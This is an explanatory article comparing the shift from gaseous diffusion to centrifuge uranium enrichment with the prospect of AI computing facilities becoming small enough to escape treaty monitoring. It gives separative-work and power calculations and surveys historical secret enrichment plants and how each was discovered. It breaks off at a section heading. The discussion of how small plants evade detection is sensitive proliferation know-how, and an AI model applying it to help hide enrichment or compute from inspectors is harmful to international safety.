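# Uranium enrichment's move from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges as a precedent for losing sight of AI computing facilities

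## Uranium enrichment, safeguards and the comparison with AI compute

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Enriched uranium fuels most nuclear power reactors and can be used as the explosive in a nuclear weapon. From the 1940s to the 1970s the main enrichment method was gaseous diffusion, which needed huge plants and enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges then replaced it, and a plant that could supply a bomb programme could now fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Some writers on controlling artificial intelligence cite this change as a precedent, because many of their proposals depend on AI data centres being large and easy to find, and better hardware could make them smaller.

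### Uranium as fuel and as explosive

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Reactor fuel contains about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to *Uranium enrichment process*, a definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Specialists call uranium low-enriched if it contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched if it contains 20 percent or more. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235.

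Governments concentrate on fissile material because the rest of a nuclear weapon is easier to obtain. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the most difficult step in building a bomb. It can be either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in a reactor. The simplest uranium weapon fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, an undated primer, says it is generally accepted that nobody could stop a country with enough of the material from building one. If that is right, the enrichment plant is the last good place to intervene to stop a uranium weapon.

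The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activity around the world, plans its work around the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. The amount of contained uranium-235 is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for processing losses, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who gives the common interpretation that a significant quantity is roughly the material needed for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb.

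The glossary also shows why the 20 percent line matters. The IAEA estimates that a state would need about seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

### Three ways to separate isotopes

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so the established industrial methods separate them by their small difference in weight. Diffusion and centrifuge plants both work on a gas, so processors first turn refined uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas at about 57°C.

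In gaseous diffusion, compressors push this gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 move very slightly faster, so they hit the barrier and pass through it a little more often. One barrier separates very little, so the plant must repeat the step through thousands of them, compressing the gas each time and removing the heat this produces. This is why diffusion plants needed long buildings, cooling towers and so much electricity. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, drew 3,000 megawatts at its peak, according to the US Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*.

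A gas centrifuge is a cylinder spinning very fast inside an evacuated casing. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a slow circulation along the cylinder's length then carries the lighter gas to one end and the heavier gas to the other. A single machine separates too little to be useful, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. Diffusion stages also form a cascade, but each centrifuge step separates far more than a diffusion step, so a centrifuge cascade needs fewer steps and much less pumping.

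Laser methods work because atoms or molecules containing different uranium isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light. A finely tuned laser can excite only those containing one isotope, which then react or take on an electric charge so that the operator can draw them off. In its primer, the Federation of American Scientists judged the approach promising but extremely difficult to master, perhaps beyond even technically advanced states.

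The size of a plant using any of these technologies is measured in separative work units (SWU), which engineers count in kilograms. The measure combines the amount of uranium a plant handles with how far the plant changes its composition. Wood and colleagues stress that SWU measures effort and is not a unit of energy. This makes it useful for comparing a diffusion plant with a centrifuge plant, because two plants of equal SWU capacity can do the same enrichment while using very different amounts of electricity.

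According to figures from the Federation of American Scientists, producing one kilogram of fuel enriched to 3.5 percent uranium-235 takes 4.3 separative work units (SWU) if the operator leaves 0.30 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Lowering that to 0.25 percent raises the work to 4.8 SWU but cuts the natural uranium needed from 7.8 kg to 7.0 kg. A large power reactor needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year. Wood and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge plant sized for one such reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A plant built only for weapons could therefore be a small fraction of the size of a commercial one.

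### From Oak Ridge to the last large diffusion plants

The centrifuge is an older idea than gaseous diffusion. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston proposed it in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first used it to separate chlorine isotopes in 1934. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges for uranium but gave up on them because nobody could yet make bearings that survived the speeds. Between 1943 and 1945, it built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that instead used gaseous diffusion, a magnetic method and a thermal one. The Oak Ridge diffusion plant ran from 1945 to 1985, according to the Australian Parliament's table of the world's enrichment plants. The United States added two more diffusion plants in the 1950s, at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio.

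The Soviet Union also started with gaseous diffusion but moved away from it sooner. It built four large enrichment plants between 1949 and 1963, all of which used diffusion at first (Podvig, 2011, *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*). Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war working in the Soviet Union, had found a durable bearing for centrifuges. Soviet plants began installing centrifuges in 1964 and finished the conversion in the early 1990s. After the Soviets released him in 1956, Zippe repeated his work in Virginia, and it contributed to the centrifuge programmes of the United States and Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium. Urenco's British plant dates from November 1976, according to the Australian table.

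France and the United States used gaseous diffusion longest. The Georges Besse plant at Tricastin in southern France stopped production on 7 June 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Georges Besse enrichment plant ceases production* (2012), which says it had operated since 1979; the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 1978. A centrifuge plant on the same site had begun production in April 2011. In the United States, Portsmouth closed in 2001 and Paducah at the end of May 2013. World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed* (2013) called Paducah the last gaseous diffusion plant in the world, which is nearly true. The WISE Uranium Project's list of nuclear facilities still shows a tiny one in Argentina and puts a question mark beside the closure of China's at Lanzhou.

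These dates are for the commercial industry, and centrifuge technology spread well before them. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan almost four decades before the Paducah diffusion plant closed, and built the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb.

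Krass (1983) warned of the danger in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The old assumption, Krass wrote, was that only the richest industrial countries could afford enrichment, because diffusion was so complex and costly, but newer methods had opened the route to smaller and poorer states. Krass also judged the arrangements for inspecting enrichment plants and controlling exports seriously inadequate. According to Wood and colleagues, one reason so few people worried was that for a long time only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges.

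### Watching a known plant and finding an unknown one

Safeguards are the measurements, inspections and surveillance the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA applies them under legal agreements with individual states. Most of these states have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items, and the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT voluntarily offer selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

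Safeguards work by deterrence, since inspectors have no power to stop a state from building a bomb. A government that expects early discovery may decide against trying, and if it tries anyway, early discovery gives other governments time to respond. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead.

When a state declares an enrichment plant, it tells inspectors where the plant is and gives them its design, usually before any uranium arrives. Inspectors can then compare the building with the drawings, measure the uranium going in and out, check the operator's records, and install seals and cameras. They are looking for removal of declared material and for secret production on declared equipment. Inspections are less able to prevent a third danger, which is that the state may openly turn the plant to making weapons material. The state's breakout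 time is how long it would then need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Centrifuges shorten that time because operators can quickly switch them from making fuel to making weapons material.

An undeclared facility is one that a state was required to report to the IAEA but did not. Inspectors have no address, drawings or records to check, so they need a tip, a purchase record, an intelligence report or a signature, meaning any trace that an outsider can observe, such as power draw, heat, a distinctive building or escaping gas. Centrifuge plants have much weaker signatures than diffusion plants did. Wood and colleagues concluded in 2008 that environmental traces could not practically reveal a covert centrifuge plant unless someone already knew where to look.

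For decades safeguards dealt mainly with declared sites. That changed after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that had comprehensive agreements. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, to test whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where a state has such a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. That conclusion rests partly on the absence of any indication of undeclared activity, which is weaker evidence now that centrifuges have made hidden enrichment plants harder to detect.

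### Why writers on AI look to enrichment

Compute oversight is the attempt to govern AI through the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run their models. It focuses on AI accelerators, which are chips built for those calculations and today are mostly graphics processors. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips make a better target than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because authorities can find, count and withhold chips, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. A rule or treaty would apply above a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold, and enforcing it would require locating every facility above that threshold. Large facilities are currently easier to find. The largest systems pack tens of thousands of accelerators into one place, along with their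 power supply and cooling, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the non-profit Epoch AI has mapped many American data centres from satellite images and building permits. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with notes, propose gathering nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. They expect this to be straightforward to verify for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that as facilities shrink, the search for hidden ones is the first part of such a regime to fail, with trouble starting below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about a kilowatt with its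 supporting equipment.

Sastry and colleagues compare an accelerator processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In both industries, a scarce and expensive input goes through a long process to make a product that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. They find the nuclear record of inspections and export controls encouraging, while granting that the analogy is imperfect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue for an international AI inspectorate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its declared design, to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips. These comparisons draw on the successes of nuclear oversight, but the same history includes a change of technology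 that shrank enrichment plants and weakened their detectable signatures. Koopmanschap and Barten expect AI hardware to move in that direction, as the same computing power fits into smaller facilities.

How worrying or reassuring the precedent is depends on whether the switch to smaller plants defeated the existing means of detection, and on what took their place.

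## Calculations of how much power and space each method needs

An analyst can estimate an enrichment plant's annual electricity use by multiplying the separative work it does in a year by the electricity its method uses per unit of work. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so the result is also a first estimate of the plant's heat signature. A plant that supplies one weapon a year uses little electricity with centrifuges and not very much even with gaseous diffusion.

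### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and sends out two. The product contains more uranium-235 than the feed did, and the waste, which engineers call tails, contains less. The separative work depends only on the masses and compositions of these streams:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and xp, xw and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function", which Wood and colleagues credit to the physicist Paul Dirac:

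V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so "value" does not measure price or usefulness. Weapons-grade uranium has a value of only 1.76 per kilogram, natural uranium has 4.87, and waste containing 0.3 percent uranium-235 has 5.77, because it is the closest of the three to a pure isotope. The formula adds up the value of everything that leaves the plant and subtracts the value of what went in. With Dirac's function, a separating device adds the same value per hour whatever mixture it is working on, provided the flow and the degree of separation stay the same. Engineers can therefore add together the work of stages that handle different mixtures.

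A plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the mass of feed equals the mass of product plus waste. The same holds for the uranium-235 alone. From these two balances, each kilogram of product needs (xp − xw) / (xf − xw) kilograms of feed. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the waste, a plant must take in 218 kg of feed and discard 217 kg of waste. Multiplying each mass by its value gives 1.8 for the product, 1,253.8 for the waste and 1,062.6 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

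The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much takes about 5,360 SWU and just over six tonnes of natural uranium. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer 2014), a lecture by a Los Alamos engineer, gives the same SWU figure and suggests 5,000 as a rule of thumb. A typical large power reactor using today's more highly enriched fuel needs 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, which is about 26 times the separative work needed for one significant quantity.

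The total depends on the assumptions. With 0.25 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, each kilogram of product would take 208 SWU. A state that started with reactor fuel would need much less work, since most of the work goes into the early enrichment.

### Electricity per separative work unit

Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per SWU, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), an Oak Ridge training manual for IAEA inspectors. The World Nuclear Association gives a range of 2,400 to 2,500 kWh. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, producing 5,360 SWU takes 12.9 million kWh. Spread over a year, that is an average of about 1.5 megawatts (MW), roughly what 1,200 American homes use.

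The centrifuge figures vary more. The World Nuclear Association gives 40 to 50 kWh per SWU, the Italian energy agency ENEA (2007) gives 50 to 60, and Whitaker gives 100. Producing the same 5,360 SWU would take an average of 31 kilowatts (kW) at 50 kWh per SWU, or 61 kW at 100 kWh. That is the power draw of 30 to 60 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect trouble finding hidden data centres.

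Estimates of the centrifuge's electricity use range from a tenth to a fiftieth of diffusion's. Boyer says a fiftieth, and La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* gives the same ratio, with 2,500 kWh for diffusion and 50 kWh for centrifuges. The American enrichment company Centrus Energy says centrifuges need 95 percent less energy, or a twentieth as much, and Whitaker's figures imply one twenty-fourth. The sources use nearly the same figure for diffusion, so the disagreement must come almost entirely from their figures for centrifuges.

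The figures probably differ partly because the machines differ in age. The World Nuclear Association's figure is for modern plants, whereas Whitaker's 100 kWh may describe an earlier generation, since the first edition of the manual appeared in 1985. It is also likely that some estimates cover only the centrifuges, while others include the pumps, the cooling and the equipment that turns uranium hexafluoride into gas and back into a solid. Few sources state which they mean. A ratio of one tenth would imply about 240 kWh per SWU, more than twice Whitaker's figure, so it looks either old or very cautious. Even at that rate, the one-weapon plant would draw only about 150 kW. The difference matters to a company paying for the power, but it would hardly change how difficult the plant is to find.

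Electricity made up 70 percent of production costs at the Paducah diffusion plant, according to its operator, and Whitaker rates the capital costs of diffusion and centrifuges as comparable. Companies therefore had good reason to switch to centrifuges, and would have done so even if nobody had wanted to hide a plant. Krass noted in 1983 that the commercial and military attractions went together, because a small, modular plant that uses little energy appeals both to a fuel company and to a government that wants a bomb.

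### Why diffusion plants were so large

The separative work formula implies that a diffusion plant could make a bomb's worth of uranium a year on 1.5 MW, yet real diffusion plants needed their own power stations. A 1.5 MW plant was never likely to work, because diffusion equipment does not scale down as smoothly as the formula. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a diffusion plant at about 10,000 watts per square metre, so a 1.5 MW plant would cover only 150 square metres, which is smaller than a tennis court.

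The number of stages is the main obstacle to building a small diffusion plant. A plant needs about 1,400 stages to make reactor fuel and thousands to make weapons-grade uranium. The number depends on the level of enrichment and hardly at all on the quantity produced, so a plant that makes enough uranium for one weapon a year needs about as many stages as one that makes enough for a hundred. Every stage needs its own compressor, barrier unit and heat exchanger. A builder could make each stage smaller, but small compressors generally waste a larger share of their power than big ones, and the plant would still need thousands of them, along with the pipes and seals between them. A very small diffusion plant would therefore use more than the 1.5 MW calculated from a large plant's efficiency.

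Diffusion plants also hold a great deal of uranium. Whitaker estimates that the equipment contains 0.1 to 0.3 kg of uranium for every SWU of annual capacity, compared with 0.0005 kg in a centrifuge plant. For a plant making one significant quantity a year, this comes to 0.5 to 1.6 tonnes of uranium for diffusion and less than 3 kg for centrifuges. The operator must fill the equipment and let uranium-235 build up towards the product end before taking anything out. Whitaker puts this start-up period at 10 to 40 days for diffusion and about an hour for centrifuges. Krass concluded that a large plant holding a large stock of uranium is hard to hide and hard to use for a purpose its designers did not intend.

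With costs like these, it made sense to build large plants and produce a lot. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter 2007), an Oak Ridge survey, lists the capacities of most of the diffusion plants in the table below. The remaining columns are calculated from those capacities as above, using 2,400 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 kWh for centrifuges.

| Diffusion plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | Equivalent in significant quantities a year | Average power with diffusion | Average power if centrifuges did the same work |
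|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | 20,000 | 4 | 5.5 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Heping, China | 200,000 | 37 | 55 MW | 1.1 MW |
| Capenhurst, United Kingdom | 350,000 | 65 | 96 MW | 2 MW |
| Pierrelatte, France | 500,000 | 93 | 140 MW | 3 MW |
| Lanzhou, China | 900,000 | 170 | 250 MW | 5 MW |
| Georges Besse, France | 10,800,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 MW | 62 MW |

Laughter warns that all such capacities are approximate, and the third column compares only amounts of separative work. Georges Besse made reactor fuel, and its operator could not simply have switched it to producing 2,000 weapons' worth of uranium a year. Still, every plant in the table except Argentina's could do enough separative work for dozens of weapons a year. Argentina's plant is evidence that a country could build a diffusion plant far smaller than the American and French ones, though it still had nearly four times the capacity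 needed for one significant quantity.

The method can be checked against the French plant, which used close to the calculated 3,000 MW. La Radioactivité reports that at full output the plant needed three to four reactors at the neighboring Tricastin nuclear power station, and the World Nuclear Association puts each of those at 915 MW. American enrichment used electricity on a similar scale. By one estimate that the World Nuclear Association cites, it took 7 percent of the country's electricity at the height of the Cold War.

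Georges Besse drew about 100,000 times as much power as a centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year, for two reasons. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work, which accounts for a factor of roughly 50. The remaining factor of about 2,000 comes from the difference in output. With the efficiency gain alone, a plant of Georges Besse's capacity would still have needed about 60 MW, enough for a sizeable industrial site.

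More importantly, centrifuges made small plants practical. Someone who wants less uranium can install fewer machines in parallel without losing much efficiency. Centrus Energy advertises this modularity to commercial customers, who can add capacity as demand grows. For AI, too, it matters how small a facility can be and still do the work a treaty is meant to control, as well as how much computing each kilowatt provides.

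### Oak Ridge and the cafeteria-sized plant

K-25 at Oak Ridge, the most famous diffusion plant, shows how much more space and power diffusion can need than centrifuges. According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, the U-shaped building measured half a mile by 1,000 feet, cost $500 million and employed 12,000 workers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that the steam power plant built to supply it became the largest in the world. Contractors moved nearly three million cubic yards of earth to level the site.

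Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and one of Wood's co-authors, has made the best-known comparison between a gaseous diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that controls on technology may no longer be enough to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted by the blogger Milan in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that K-25, a diffusion plant, had some 12,000 staff and 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp estimated that in 2014 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

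The published power figures are consistent with Kemp's description. Wood and colleagues say that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to an average food services facility. At that density, a plant drawing 30 to 60 kW would occupy about 200 to 400 square metres, and a modest generator could run it. Kemp co-wrote the article that supplied the 160-watt figure, so this checks the arithmetic more than it independently confirms the description.

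Other estimates of floor area differ because they assume plants with different tasks. Wood and colleagues say a covert plant could fit into 500 square metres, but their plant would start with low-enriched uranium, for which much of the enrichment work is already done. Krass allowed a few thousand square metres, including all the supporting equipment, for a plant that supplies uranium for several weapons a year. K-25 covered 44 acres, or about 178,000 square metres, far more than any of these plants would need.

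The comparison is, however, a lopsided measure of technical progress. K-25 was a crash wartime project. Krass recounts that construction began before anyone had designed a barrier that could withstand uranium hexafluoride, and more than a third of the work was finished before the problem was solved. The builders had no pilot plant to teach them how to economise. K-25 also had a different task from Kemp's plant. During the war it supplied slightly enriched uranium to the magnetic separators that finished the material for the Hiroshima bomb, and afterwards the United States used diffusion to build up an arsenal. Kemp's plant makes enough for one bomb a year. The comparison better shows what a government had to build to get started. In the 1940s it needed an industrial complex with its own power station, but two decades later it could have used a single hall, provided it had the machines and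 people who knew how to run them.

### The size of a signature and the chance of detection

An analyst can use these calculations to work out how much heat a plant gives off and how much electricity it needs, but not whether anyone would notice. That depends on what else in the area is warm or uses power, which sensors are available, and whether anyone has a reason to examine the building.

Oak Ridge shows that even a very large project can keep its purpose secret from the public. The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* explains that the Army wanted land near major power and water supplies but isolated by natural barriers, to keep the work secret. By the summer of 1944 the new town had 50,000 inhabitants, yet the American public learned what it was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. There were no satellites then, and a plant like K-25 would be much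 harder to keep secret today.

Satellites can detect heat from diffusion plants, but how useful this is depends on the task. Dill (2015), a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, reported that China's diffusion plant at Jinkouhe looked hot in thermal images from the American satellite Landsat 8. This is the Heping plant in the table, for which the calculation gives about 55 MW. Dill had not yet worked out how hot the plant was, which an analyst would need to know to estimate its output. Bernstein, of Sandia National Laboratories, had concluded in 2001 that satellite thermal images were not reliable enough to verify even very large diffusion plants without other evidence. Bernstein still thought they could help inspectors monitor known plants, for instance by showing when a visit was worthwhile.

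Wood and colleagues conclude that a centrifuge plant's calculated heat, 160 watts per square metre, makes it impossible to detect by infrared imaging. Dill likewise would not expect such a plant to show up in Landsat 8 images. Kemp told MIT News that plutonium production is easier to detect than enrichment. His first reason was that nearly all of it happens in reactors, which give off a lot of heat.

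A report about North Korea suggests that "impossible" is too strong. Space Daily's *New North Korean uranium plant in operation* relays a South Korean newspaper's claim that South Korean and American infrared cameras detected heat when centrifuges started up in a new plant at Yongbyon. The claim rests on one unnamed official, and the South Korean defence ministry would not comment on it. If the claim is true, intelligence agencies can detect a centrifuge plant's heat when they are already watching the site. They knew the location of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, whereas Wood and colleagues were chiefly concerned with plants at unknown locations.

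## The record of secret enrichment plants and how they were found

The calculations imply that a large diffusion plant should be easy to find and a small centrifuge plant very hard. The record of secret enrichment plants, which governments have built since the 1940s, only partly fits this. Two plants using energy-intensive methods stayed hidden for years, while outsiders learned of several centrifuge plants before those plants had enriched much uranium. Outsiders usually found out through informants, purchases or the government's own announcement. As far as has been disclosed, the first clue never came from a plant's heat, power use or escaping gas.

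The table lists ten cases at nine sites, in the order work began. "Secret" is broader here than "undeclared", because the Soviet Union, Pakistan and Argentina had no duty to report these plants to the IAEA. The fourth column generally gives the date a plant became public, but intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier.

| Site | Method | Work began | Outsiders learned | What gave it away |
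|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk, Soviet Union | Diffusion | 1946 | By 1958 | Probably people, including German scientists who had worked in the Soviet programme |
| Novouralsk, Soviet Union | Centrifuge | 1955 | Decades later | Unclear; US analysts still thought it unlikely in 1964 |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Centrifuge | About 1976 | 1978–79 | Purchases of equipment in Europe |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | Diffusion | 1978 | 18 November 1983 | Argentina announced it |
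| Tarmiya, Iraq | Electromagnetic | Mid to late 1980s | Mid-1991 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | Centrifuge | About 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group |
| Kangson, North Korea (suspected) | Centrifuge | Early 2000s | 2018 | Leaked intelligence, then satellite images |
| Fordow, Iran | Centrifuge | 2006–07 (disputed) | September 2009 | Western intelligence, and a letter from Iran |
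| Yongbyon, North Korea | Centrifuge | 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| Isfahan, Iran | Presumably centrifuge | Unknown | 12 June 2025 | Iran declared it |

### Measuring a diffusion plant from a magazine photograph

The CIA studied the Urals power grid to estimate an enrichment plant's output from its electricity use. According to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a declassified CIA article, the agency already knew about the plant, a diffusion plant at Novouralsk that it called Verkh-Neyvinsk. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the power supply around Boston, found a useful photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a diagram of power stations and transmission lines on the wall. Soviet censors had covered the names and meters.

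Reeves began with stations that matched other sources. One had an unusual arrangement of lines that also appeared in a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. British visitors had counted the generators at two other stations in 1957, and two panels on the wall had the same numbers of dots. Reeves then worked outwards from these stations using 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from former prisoners of war, and photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region. A Soviet book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles, but when Reeves measured that distance along the railway, it ended at Novouralsk.

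In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and the pictures showed that the estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

This was a remarkable achievement, but Reeves was measuring a plant that the CIA had already found. The margin of error was 150 MW, about 100 times the calculated power draw of a diffusion plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year and roughly 2,500 times that of a centrifuge plant doing the same work. The method could not have detected either. It also could not always show what a large user of electricity was doing. Reeves found that another closed site in the Urals was consuming up to 100 MW, but the U-2 photographs were needed to show that the site made and stored nuclear weapons.

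The earliest leads on Soviet sites came largely from people. German and Austrian scientists worked in the Soviet programme after the war, and the Germans gave the West much of its first information about facilities, staff and technical plans, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how analysts combined traces of these scientists with other scraps of evidence. Aerial photographs helped later but were harder to interpret than the CIA had hoped. According to the agency's *Mission to Birch Woods*, experts needed months because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants rather than copying American ones. By 1965, Bukharin writes, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made material for weapons.

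### The switch that American analysts missed

The Americans found the buildings, but that did not show them what was inside. In October 1955 the Soviet government decided to build a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, which began operating in 1957. Centrifuges had therefore been running there for about two years when Reeves was estimating the site's power supply. Bukharin (2004) recounts in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* that the next installation, which was industrial-scale, went inside one of the existing diffusion buildings. A much larger centrifuge plant followed in three phases between 1962 and 1964.

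In July 1964, when that plant was complete or nearly complete, US analysts judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that significant Soviet production by centrifuge was unlikely, because a country with so much diffusion capacity seemed to have little need for another method. They had some reason to be more cautious, since American agents had met Zippe after he left the Soviet centrifuge programme. Senior US officials had also warned that determined countries might build centrifuge plants in secret, more than 50 years before the National Security Archive published *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which describes their warnings.

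It is not clear when Western agencies learned of the Soviet switch to centrifuges. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that Moscow had concealed their industrial use for over 30 years. Soviet officials chose not to challenge Zippe's Western patents because they feared revealing that they were using the technology.

The switch also made electricity use a less reliable guide to output. Even in 1965, according to Bukharin's intelligence history, the Americans had fairly accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it. By the time the Soviet Union had finished replacing diffusion, its enrichment complex used about a tenth as much electricity as before and had two to three times the capacity. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have underestimated its output by a factor of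 20 to 30. The fall in power use could have been a clue to the switch, but it could also have meant that the country was making less enriched uranium.

### Pilcaniyeu and Tarmiya

Argentina's military government kept a diffusion programme secret for more than five years. Nuclear officials proposed the plant on 14 June 1978 and signed its founding document on 2 August, according to the historian Dunlap. They planned a capacity of 2,000 to 20,000 SWU a year. Engineers tested the process near the ski resort of Bariloche and enriched a one-gram sample in February 1981. They built the plant at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet about 40 miles from the resort.

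Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's nuclear commission, announced on 18 November 1983 that the country could enrich uranium. President Bignone told Brazil's president the same day in a letter (Bignone (1983), *Letter, Argentinian President Bignone to Brazilian President Figueiredo*). US intelligence had not anticipated it, the Washington Post (1983) reported. An American estimate, *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falkland's Defeat* (1982), had described Argentina as determined to master the whole nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment. But the CIA acknowledged in *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) that it had seen no sign of serious interest in a diffusion plant and did not know how Argentina had obtained the technology. The CIA also thought the announcement had surprised the incoming civilian government, but Dunlap writes that Castro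 Madero had secretly briefed the president-elect a week earlier.

The facility that escaped notice was small and barely worked. Its planned capacity would have required only about 0.5 to 5.5 MW, and most of that capacity did not yet exist. In the last test before the announcement, the equipment raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.711 to just 0.781 percent. The CIA's 1985 study *Argentina* still showed the diffusion plant as under construction. Argentina had hidden several years of development and construction, which is easier than hiding a diffusion plant that is producing enough uranium for a bomb.

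The failure to detect Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was more serious. The plant used electromagnetic separation, the method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. A magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. The equipment is bulky and uses a lot of electricity, and the United States had stopped using the method to produce weapons uranium soon after the war. Few analysts expected another country to revive it. As a member of the NPT, Iraq should have declared the plant but did not.

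The coalition bombed Tarmiya during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing its purpose. IAEA inspectors visited in May, after the war, and could not work out its purpose either. An Iraqi defector then described the programme to American officials, and in late June inspectors at another site photographed trucks carrying away the separation equipment. Iraq admitted the programme in July. Tarmiya's buildings were visible to satellites before the war, but analysts had no reason to connect them with enrichment. They had assumed that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would choose the enrichment method it was using.

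### Centrifuge plants in Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

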